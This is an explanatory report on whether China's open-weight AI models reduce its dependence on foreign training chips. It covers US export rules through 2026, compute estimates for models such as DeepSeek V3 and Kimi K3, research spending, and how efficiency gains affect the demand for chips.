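# Whether Open-Source AI Models from China Reduce Its Dependence on Foreign Training Chips

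## What does it mean to depend on foreign training chips?

Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, develop large language models that anyone can download. Developing these models takes a lot of computation on specialised chips, the best of which come from US firms, chiefly Nvidia. Since October 2022 the US government has limited which of these chips China can buy. The quality and popularity of the Chinese models have led many people to ask whether the limits still matter and whether China still needs the chips, which depends largely on what "need" means.

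### Accelerators and the life of a model

An accelerator is a chip designed for the calculations that AI models require. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and generating text requires multiplying and adding with them. An accelerator can do many thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor can do only a few. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known accelerators, and Huawei's Ascend processors are a leading Chinese alternative.

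Training an AI model requires accelerators with fast arithmetic, fast memory, fast links to other chips and suitable software. Data has to reach the chip as fast as the chip can use it, so accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits right beside the processor. A large training job also uses thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange results, and slow links between them leave chips idle. Developers wrote most AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its own chips. US rules have at various times targeted the arithmetic, the links and the memory.

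A model goes through three stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. In post-training, developers shape it for use by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and applying reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. In inference, the finished model runs to produce output. Developers pre-train a model once, but inference continues for as long as people use it.

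A rule of thumb gives the computing that training takes:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The result is in FLOP, single operations such as one addition or one multiplication. The six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter per token. Predicting a token takes about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations. Inference needs only the prediction, so it takes about two. "Active" matters because many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with 200 billion parameters that uses 20 billion at a time takes roughly as much computation to train, per token, as an ordinary model with 20 billion.

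Training that model on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 20 billion × 10 trillion, or 1.2 × 10²⁴, FLOP. If each accelerator can in theory perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 40% of this goes into the model's own calculations (a share called utilisation), a thousand chips would finish in about five weeks. With half the chip speed or half the utilisation, the job would take ten weeks, or five weeks with two thousand chips.

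### What an open release contains

Most of the Chinese models described as open-source are more accurately called open-weight, because their developers usually publish only the weights. Anyone can rebuild open-source software from its source code, but rebuilding a language model would take its training data and training code. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study of the Chinese field, note that many people call a model truly open-source only if both are released, and that few developers go so far.

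With the weights, a user can run the model on their own machines and adapt it, within the terms of its licence. Those terms have loosened. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that DeepSeek restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its V3 model in December 2024, then released the more capable R1 under the MIT License, which permits almost anything. But the weights do not enable anyone to repeat the training that produced them. Even if a developer published all the data and code, others would still need the accelerators.

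### The US rules, 2022 to 2025

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, restricted exports of the most powerful chips for training language models and of equipment for making semiconductors. The chip limit applied to accelerators that combined high arithmetic speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia therefore made a version of the H100, its best chip at the time, for Chinese customers. This chip, the H800, was essentially as fast at AI arithmetic, but Nvidia cut its link speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second.

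The H800 stayed legal for about a year. In October 2023 BIS announced a revision, in force from 17 November, that kept the China-wide licence requirement and aimed to close loopholes, according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. The revision replaced the link-speed test with one based on arithmetic speed, both in total and relative to chip size, which brought the H800 under the restrictions. Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but slightly faster memory, which made it much more useful for inference than for pre-training. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 as well, and in July it relented.

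The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that since November 2023 the revised rules have also required exporters to have a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the receiving office or subsidiary is in another country.

Earlier chip limits had covered finished accelerators. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory as a separate component, including memory made outside the United States. This affects Chinese accelerators more than Nvidia's, because Chinese companies that design their own chips still have to obtain the memory.

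The broader AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide, tiered licensing system for advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

### The H200 and the rules in December 2026

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, JD Supra reported. Unlike the H20, the H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed. It also has more and faster memory than the H100.

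The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formalized the change on 15 January 2026. Until then, officials had reviewed applications to sell such chips under a "presumption of denial", meaning they would normally refuse. They now review applications case by case for chips with a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

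Case-by-case review still comes with conditions. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. Sales to China may not delay American orders, an independent US laboratory must test the chips before export, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for everything else, including sales to the foreign offices of Chinese companies.

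Chinese companies could still rent chips that US export rules barred them from buying. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces this to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export regulations. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, limits this access. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems like those that online shops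 and social media companies use. It also adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster. That is about 760 H200s, enough to train the model with 20 billion active parameters from the earlier example in about six or seven weeks. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips to train a model of that size without triggering the new requirement, but not nearly enough to train a very large one.

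BIS's summary of the November rule lists no change to the January policy on the H200, so that policy appears to still apply in early December 2026.

| Transaction | US policy |
|---|---|
| H200-class or weaker advanced chips, from the United States to users in China | Licence required; case-by-case review, with conditions |
| Faster chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, to China | Licence required; presumption of denial |
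| Advanced chips to a Chinese company's operations in other countries | Licence required; presumption of denial |
| Advanced chips for data centres abroad that rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Licence required since 19 November 2026; case-by-case review |

US approval to sell chips to China does not guarantee their supply. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200 family to China in the quarter ending 25 October, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

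Congress may tighten the rules further. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that lawmakers had agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, including one that would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. BIS already presumes against such sales, but a statute would stop the administration from reversing that policy as it did with the H200.

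### Three senses of dependence

In the narrowest sense, a Chinese developer depends on foreign chips if it cannot train a given model without them. Dependence can also be measured by how much more the developer would spend on chips, electricity and engineers' time without Nvidia's hardware, or by how far the resulting model would fall behind the frontier models, the most capable in the world at the time.

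A laboratory can depend on foreign chips in some of these senses but not others, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has domestic accelerators that deliver half the useful speed of an H200, and wants to train the model from the earlier example. It needs about 2,000 of them for five weeks, instead of 1,000 H200s. If the machines and software work reliably, training is feasible, costs perhaps twice as much, and takes little or no extra time. A model that takes a hundred times as much compute would need 200,000 domestic chips for the same five weeks. If the country's factories cannot supply that many to one customer, extra money will not help, and the laboratory must train something smaller or wait. In that case, the laboratory can train the first model without foreign chips but remains well behind the frontier.

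Each sense also requires its own evidence. One well-documented training run on Chinese chips is enough to show feasibility for a model of that size, but it reveals little about cost unless the developer also discloses how many chips it used and for how long. Measuring lag requires comparing the world's best models with the best models trained without foreign chips. The second group may not include China's best models, since Chinese developers have bought and rented many Nvidia chips. Because the world's best models also keep improving, a developer can make progress every year without reducing its lag.

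An accelerator designed in China can still depend on foreign suppliers. It may contain Korean memory or come from a factory that relies on imported equipment. When a company switches from Nvidia to such a chip, China still depends on foreign suppliers, but at an earlier point in the supply chain.

### Better models and open models

Chinese AI models have become much better, and Chinese companies have released many of them openly. Discussions of Chinese AI tend to merge these two developments, both of which Meinhardt and colleagues document. In December 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best open model from a US laboratory on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers and vote. (The researchers warn that developers can game such rankings.) Chinese developers also accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing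 models, in the year to August 2025, against 15.8% for US developers. These figures are evidence of the models' quality and reach, but not of which chips the developers used.

Better models reduce the need for foreign chips only if the improvement came from something other than more foreign chips, such as more efficient design. Meinhardt and colleagues link the popularity in China of one such design, mixture-of-experts, to the shortage of computing power that US controls created. Releasing a model openly can also spare other developers from pre-training their own, though it doesn't reduce the compute used to train the released model.

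Laboratories can make that saving without a good Chinese model. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many Chinese laboratories built their first systems on Llama, an open-weight model from the US company Meta, and so avoided repeating pre-training that Meta had already done. Baidu, by contrast, trained its own Ernie 4.5 models and released their weights in June 2025, after long arguing for keeping models closed. The release gave other developers something to build on but did not reduce the number of chips Baidu had needed to train the models.

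## How much computing does it take to train a leading model?

When DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, it estimated that training had cost about $5.6 million, far less than most people assumed a leading model cost. DeepSeek had used 2,048 H800s, the chips with slower links that Nvidia made for China, for about eight weeks. This took 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

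The $5.6 million price covers only the official training run. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* quotes DeepSeek's statement that it excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one feature of a model to see what it contributes.) The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips. Although DeepSeek was open about the missing research costs, much of the public took the figure as the full cost of the model.

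In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model it made by applying reinforcement learning to V3. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that September that this extra step took 147,000 H800 hours and cost $294,000, at the same $2 an hour. Because R1 could not exist without V3, its training cost should include V3's, which brings the total to about $5.9 million, not counting research.

These figures are now history, and Chinese developers have since trained much larger models. But they are still the most detailed public accounts of what a strong model cost to train, and they can be checked. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives:

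6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Dividing this by the reported chip time gives about 330 trillion operations a second for each H800, a third of the chip's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. That is an ordinary level of utilisation, so the reported hours fit the reported model, and there is no need to suppose that DeepSeek secretly used extra chips for the final run.

### How DeepSeek and Moonshot save computation

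Mixture-of-experts routing saves the most computing. Each layer of a language model has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and holds most of the layer's parameters. In nearly all of V3's layers, DeepSeek split this part into 256 small networks called experts. A router scores these experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. One more expert processes every token, so V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

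An ordinary model with 671 billion parameters would have taken 18 times as much compute to train on the same text, but it would probably also have been better. The fair comparison is with an ordinary model of equal quality, which would have between 37 billion and 671 billion parameters, so the true saving in compute is less than 18-fold.

Routers tend to favour a few experts, which leaves the other experts poorly trained and the chips that hold them idle. Developers used to discourage this by adding a penalty for uneven use, but the penalty can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead raised or lowered each expert's score by a fixed step, depending on how busy the expert was. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that Moonshot AI, in its newer Kimi K3, calculates the whole correction at once from the distribution of scores. Tokens must also travel between chips to reach their experts,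 and the H800's slower links made this harder. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines and had chips calculate while data was in transit.

Another technique reduces the memory that attention needs. When a model writes text, it keeps a record of every earlier token in each layer, called the key-value cache, so that it does not have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. This cache takes up a lot of memory when the text is long. DeepSeek's "multi-head latent attention" stores a short vector for each token and reconstructs the fuller record from it. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that V2, its first model with this design, needed 93% less cache than its predecessor. The technique mostly helps inference, and in training it matters mainly for reinforcement learning, where the model writes many trial answers.

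DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers take half the memory, and an H800 can in theory multiply them twice as fast. But eight bits can represent only 256 values, and rounding errors can build up over a long run. DeepSeek therefore divided the numbers into small blocks, each with its own scale, and added up the products at higher precision. It kept the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits. Using 8-bit numbers reduces the chip time per operation but not the number of operations in the formula.

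The formula leaves out most of the work of attention. This work is minor for short texts, but in standard attention the model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the comparisons. DeepSeek introduced sparse attention in September 2025, after V3 and R1. A quick scoring step picks the 2,048 earlier tokens that seem most relevant to the current one, and the model attends only to those.

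Moonshot chose a different method for Kimi K3. Three quarters of its attention layers keep a running summary of fixed size instead of looking back at each token, so their computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The summary loses some detail, so Moonshot kept one standard attention layer after every three of these. Both methods save little computation in early pre-training, when developers mostly use short passages, but much more when a model trains on long documents or on agent tasks with many steps.

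### Kimi K3 took several times as much computing as V3

*Kimi K2* (2025) describes Moonshot's previous large model, which had 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than for V3. Moonshot released a much bigger model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and sends each token to 16 of 896 experts, according to the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026).

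Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens K3 learned from. The analyst Ryan Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, assumed 35 trillion, the amount that the delivery company Meituan reported for its LongCat-2.0 model. With that assumption:

6 × 104 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Cunningham's estimate is 2.4 × 10²⁵. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty about how much data Moonshot used. If Moonshot used only as many tokens as it did for K2, the total would be about 1.0 × 10²⁵, and with 50 trillion tokens it would be 3.1 × 10²⁵.

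In the middle case, K3 took about seven times as much computing as K2. Moonshot also reports an improvement of about 2.5 times in "scaling efficiency", which roughly means that K2's methods would have needed 2.5 times as much computing for the same result. More computing therefore contributed more to the advance than better methods did, even with the lowest of the three token counts. The cluster that trained V3 in eight weeks would have needed about a year to train K3.

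These totals also leave out post-training, which has become a large undertaking. For K3, Moonshot trained nine "teacher" models with reinforcement learning and then distilled them into one. Across training and evaluation, it created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual machines where the model can practise tasks.

In Moonshot's own tests, K3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the most powerful proprietary models, and Moonshot priced it accordingly. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives the price as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and notes that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek with R1, was not offering a discount substitute.

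### The largest American runs

Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the largest training run with a public estimate. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 150 times as much as V3 and more than 20 times the middle estimate for K3. Epoch finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

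Newer American models have probably used more training compute than Grok 4, which dates from July 2025, but their developers rarely publish enough to confirm this. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has speculated that Anthropic used around 10²⁷ FLOP to train Claude Mythos, which it previewed in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes this guess and notes that it roughly fits Epoch's long-run trend, but found no reliable estimates for recent models. If the trend has continued, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would take about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than a hundred times the estimate for K3.

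A model's quality does not depend only on how much computing went into training it. In 2025 OpenAI used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for the model before it, according to the news publication Transformer. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, so a model as good as Grok 4 may have needed less computing than Grok 4 used. The same essay puts R1 at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that R1 roughly matched on some benchmarks, at ten times that, though it calls the o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate".

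### Liang Wenfeng's estimate

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, apparently estimated what it would take to match the largest models. The estimate comes from a transcript of a nearly four-hour private meeting with potential investors. Feng (2026), in the *South China Morning Post*, dates the meeting to May 2026, while Cunningham connects it with a funding round in July. The transcript began circulating in the Chinese AI industry on 22 July and soon spread on social media.

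DeepSeek did not confirm that the transcript was genuine, but its reported behaviour suggests that it was. Cunningham cites a Bloomberg report that the company paused its next funding round and that Liang was frustrated that confidential discussions had become public. The wording and numbers may still contain transcription errors.

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told a financing meeting that the largest models activate about 800 billion parameters, while Chinese models still activated only tens of billions. He said DeepSeek could not afford to train a model that big, and that training alone would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s. His remarks appear in *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a selection of quotations from the meeting transcript published by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng.

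By the formula, training a model with 800 billion active parameters on 35 trillion tokens would take about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 GB300s could in theory complete a run the size of K3's in about five days, which implies about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. At that rate, the larger model would take about five weeks to train. Breakdowns and restarts would add time, but the run would still be practical, so Liang's number of Nvidia chips is reasonable.

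| Training run | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 50,000 GB300s, in theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Under a day |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Under a day |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 5 days |
| Liang's largest model | 800 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 5 weeks |
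| Grok 4 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 5 × 10²⁶ | 15 weeks |

The Huawei figure looks more optimistic. Cunningham's estimates imply that 200,000 Huawei chips would need about 12 weeks for the same run, so four of them would not fully replace one GB300 in training.

It is harder to judge whether the largest models activate 800 billion parameters. American developers keep such numbers secret, and Liang may have been guessing. A model of that size would need about 100 trillion tokens to use as much compute as Grok 4, and about 200 trillion to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Developers could reach those totals by repeating data or doing a lot of reinforcement learning, but the largest models may also be bigger than Liang thought. A figure of 800 billion fits a training run of one or two times 10²⁶ FLOP better than one of 10²⁷.

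Either way, DeepSeek was far from able to train such a model. Liang said that it had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. If each ran as fast as the H800s that trained V3, the 800-billion-parameter model would occupy all of them for almost ten months, leaving none for research or for serving users.

### Most research computing goes on other things

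Research takes more computing than the final training run does. Before a laboratory commits to a large run, it trains many smaller models to compare designs and mixtures of data. It also uses existing models to generate training text, and trains some models it never releases.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of research computing spending that went to final training runs at three companies. Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their total spending on research computing when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP used to train each released model, converted it into dollars using a range of chip rents and utilisation rates, and compared the result with the company's total. They did the same for OpenAI in 2024, but had to estimate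 its total as well.

| Company | Spending on research computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The shares are uncertain, especially MiniMax's. About 40% of its estimated training compute went into one video model, Hailuo 02, for which Denain and Wu had only a rough estimate. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, which is a lower bound because they could not remove the research behind those models from the total. Z.ai's total covers only computing it bought from other companies, so the final runs may have been an even smaller part of its research computing.

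The shares also measure money, not operations. Chips do less useful work per hour in research because they sit idle between experiments and lose time to debugging and failed jobs. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending. Denain and Wu give no separate figure for failed runs, and the developers' reports on finished models do not help much. DeepSeek said it never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint while training V3, and Moonshot reported no sudden jumps in error during K2's pre-training. These smooth runs resulted partly from earlier experiments, whose cost is not included in the price of the final run.

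If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern as these three companies', the $5.6 million for V3 would imply between $25 million and $58 million of research computing in total. This is only an illustration, since DeepSeek has not published its research spending. It certainly had more chips than the final run used. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund Liang also founded, shared about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. The estimate is hard to reconcile with Liang's later figure of 20,000 chips, most of them new, but even a fraction of 50,000 would be much more than the 2,048 that trained V3.

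A developer that follows others might be able to skip many of the experiments by reading published papers, hiring people who know what worked, or studying a rival's model. Denain and Wu expected such companies to spend a larger share on final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax appears to, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to confirm a pattern. Both Chinese companies still spent several times as much on other research computing as on their final runs.

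Some research needs few chips. Liang said that work on chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, depended mostly on ideas. But he also called computing resources DeepSeek's biggest bottleneck. One reason is that a method may help a small model but not a large one, and finding out takes a large experiment.

The biggest American laboratories have far more capacity for such experiments. OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Denain and Wu estimate that about $500 million of that, or some 7%, went to final training runs. The rest went to research and to inference for customers.

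Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that it split its computing that year roughly evenly between research and inference. If half of those chips ran as fast as DeepSeek's H800s did, they would need a little over three hours to perform as many operations as V3's pre-training required, and less than a day to match K3's. A laboratory would not train one model on so many chips, but it could use them to run hundreds of experiments at once.

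## Do more efficient models reduce the demand for chips?

If a new method can train the same model with a third of the computation, a developer needs only a third of the chips. This leads to the argument that Chinese developers can make up for their lack of accelerators by becoming more efficient. Ngai and Leung (2026), in *China isn’t trying to beat the U.S. at AI*, call Chinese AI companies "skinny athletes" that became efficient because money and high-end chips were scarce. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made a similar claim in the leaked transcript. In the quotations that 凤凰网科技 selected, he puts DeepSeek about two years behind the United States with a twentieth of the computing, though he also gives shorter estimates of the lag.

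The calculation is correct for a developer that wants to train the same model as before. But most leading developers want to train a better one, and their competitors can often use the new method too.

### Access and performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that the same spending produces a better model, which helps every developer, including those that already spend the most.

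Suppose one developer has enough chips for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP and another has enough for 10²⁶. A new method then cuts the computation needed to train a given model to a third. Without buying more chips, the smaller developer can now train a model that would previously have taken 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the larger developer can train one that would have taken 3 × 10²⁶. The smaller developer would still need more than three times its current computing power to match the larger developer's old model, and ten times its current computing power to match the new one.

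The result changes if the two developers do not benefit equally. This table shows how much computing each developer's run would be worth under the old methods:

| Situation | Smaller developer (FLOP) | Larger developer (FLOP) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 1 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 10 times |
| Both save a factor of three | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 10 times |
| Only the smaller developer has the method | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 times |
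| The method saves the larger developer a factor of six | 3 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁶ | 20 times |

The gap can also be measured as a delay. If a method like this appeared every year and the smaller developer never added chips, it would match the larger developer's original model in a little over two years. If its computing power also grew fivefold a year, as training compute for frontier language models has, it would take about ten months. Better methods will eventually let a developer match any given model, but a developer with more chips will do so sooner.

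Efficiency can reduce the demand for chips when a better model would be of little use. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a cheaper way to train one just saves money. A smaller developer can also catch up in such a field, because the leader has almost no room to improve. Leading language models are still improving, and their developers have mostly combined better methods with more computing power, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

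Pilz and colleagues give two reasons why the real gap may grow even if a method works equally well for everyone. The biggest spenders have increased their spending faster than others, and they have become more secretive about their methods. OpenAI published details of the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many of their methods, so richer competitors can copy them.

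### Do larger developers gain more from better methods?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether the efficiency gains from better methods depend on the size of the training run. They started from an estimate by Ho and colleagues that a developer training a language model in 2023 could get the same result as in 2012 with 1/22,000 of the computation.

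To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues took a small Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and changed its components one at a time. They measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements cut the computation by less than half. Together, the tested improvements made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate savings would have given a factor of 21.7, so some of the improvements overlapped. Even with published estimates for other advances, such as better training data, the total gain stayed below a factor of 100.

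The researchers then trained Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of accuracy and 29 times at a more demanding one. Extrapolating this trend to training runs of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text contributed another factor of 3.7. With smaller improvements included, the total efficiency gain was a factor of 3,360. The two large changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, which counts each tenfold gain equally.

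For very small runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, methods may have improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement the researchers attribute to hardware over ten years.

They also estimate that the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs grows by 63% a year if computing budgets grow 4.1-fold a year. This implies that a developer with ten times as much computing power as another saves about 2.2 times as much by switching to Transformers, which is close to the figure in the last row of the table.

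That change no longer separates Chinese developers from American ones, since both use Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues also compared a modern Transformer with one that lacked several improvements made since 2017, and found almost no difference in how the two scaled. Ordinary refinements therefore seem to save large and small developers about the same proportion of compute. If this also holds for DeepSeek's and Moonshot's techniques, they leave the gap unchanged once everyone adopts them. But the researchers did not test mixture-of-experts models, and relied instead on a published estimate that this design halves the compute needed.

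A developer with few chips is at greater risk from another change as large as the Transformer. It would gain less from the new method and might not recognise its value, because a method that helps greatly in a large training run can look unremarkable in a small experiment.

These results may not apply to current models, because the largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while K3 uses 104 billion for each token. The two large changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference in scaling by 25% in either direction. Some earlier studies found that a network's design has little effect on how it scales, but one on speech found, as this one did, that Transformers improved faster than LSTMs. The analysis also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning was worth a tenfold increase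 in pre-training compute, though reasoning models also need much more computation to answer a question.

### How developers with few chips keep up

In April 2026 Epoch AI examined whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could make up the difference. Several Chinese companies are in roughly this position. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

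Such a developer could invent better methods than its richer rivals. Scarcity gives it a reason to try unusual ideas, and it loses less when a training run fails. But it has fewer chips for testing whether ideas work at scale, and less money for researchers. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Modern Transformer language models and reasoning models both came from companies with a lot of computing power, so Epoch AI doubts that poorer developers will innovate faster.

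They can also copy. The knowledge that something is possible, and roughly how it works, spreads fastest. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other developers produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Similarly, a small academic team built a rival to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months, using only a general description and about half the compute. The rival was less accurate, scoring about 80% on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%.

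Practical knowledge spreads more slowly. A developer may know that a rival used reinforcement learning but still have to build the practice tasks, set up the software and find out which settings work. Even if it learned every detail on the day the rival released its model, it would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai spend heavily on computing for research, which suggests that they still need to run their own experiments despite copying others. Richer developers also copy from poorer ones, especially those that publish their work.

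Epoch AI thinks distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, helps poorer developers most. It guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several, which would leave a gap of perhaps two or three times between the two developers in the example. It concludes that efficiency probably can't make up for having a tenth of the computing power, though it considers the evidence thin and does not rule out a breakthrough. Epoch AI also expects AI systems to do more of the research themselves, which would favour companies that can run more copies of the best models.

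### When cheaper use raises total use

Companies also need chips for inference, and more efficient models can even increase that demand. If each answer takes less computation, the developer can charge less, and people may use the model more. Economists call this the rebound effect. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places.

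Whether more efficient models reduce the demand for chips depends on how much more people use them when the price falls. Suppose a new method cuts the computation per token to a third, and the price falls too. If people then use twice as many tokens, the developer needs a third fewer chips than before. If they use three times as many, it needs the same number, and if they use six times as many, it needs twice as many.

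Chinese officials publish how many tokens AI models process each day. TechNode (2025) and Zhu, in *China’s Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months*, report the figures up to March 2026, which come from the head of the national data agency. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reports the June 2026 figure.

| Date | Tokens a day in China |
|---|---|
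| Early 2024 | 100 billion |
| End of June 2025 | More than 30 trillion |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion |
| March 2026 | More than 140 trillion |
| June 2026 | More than 500 trillion |

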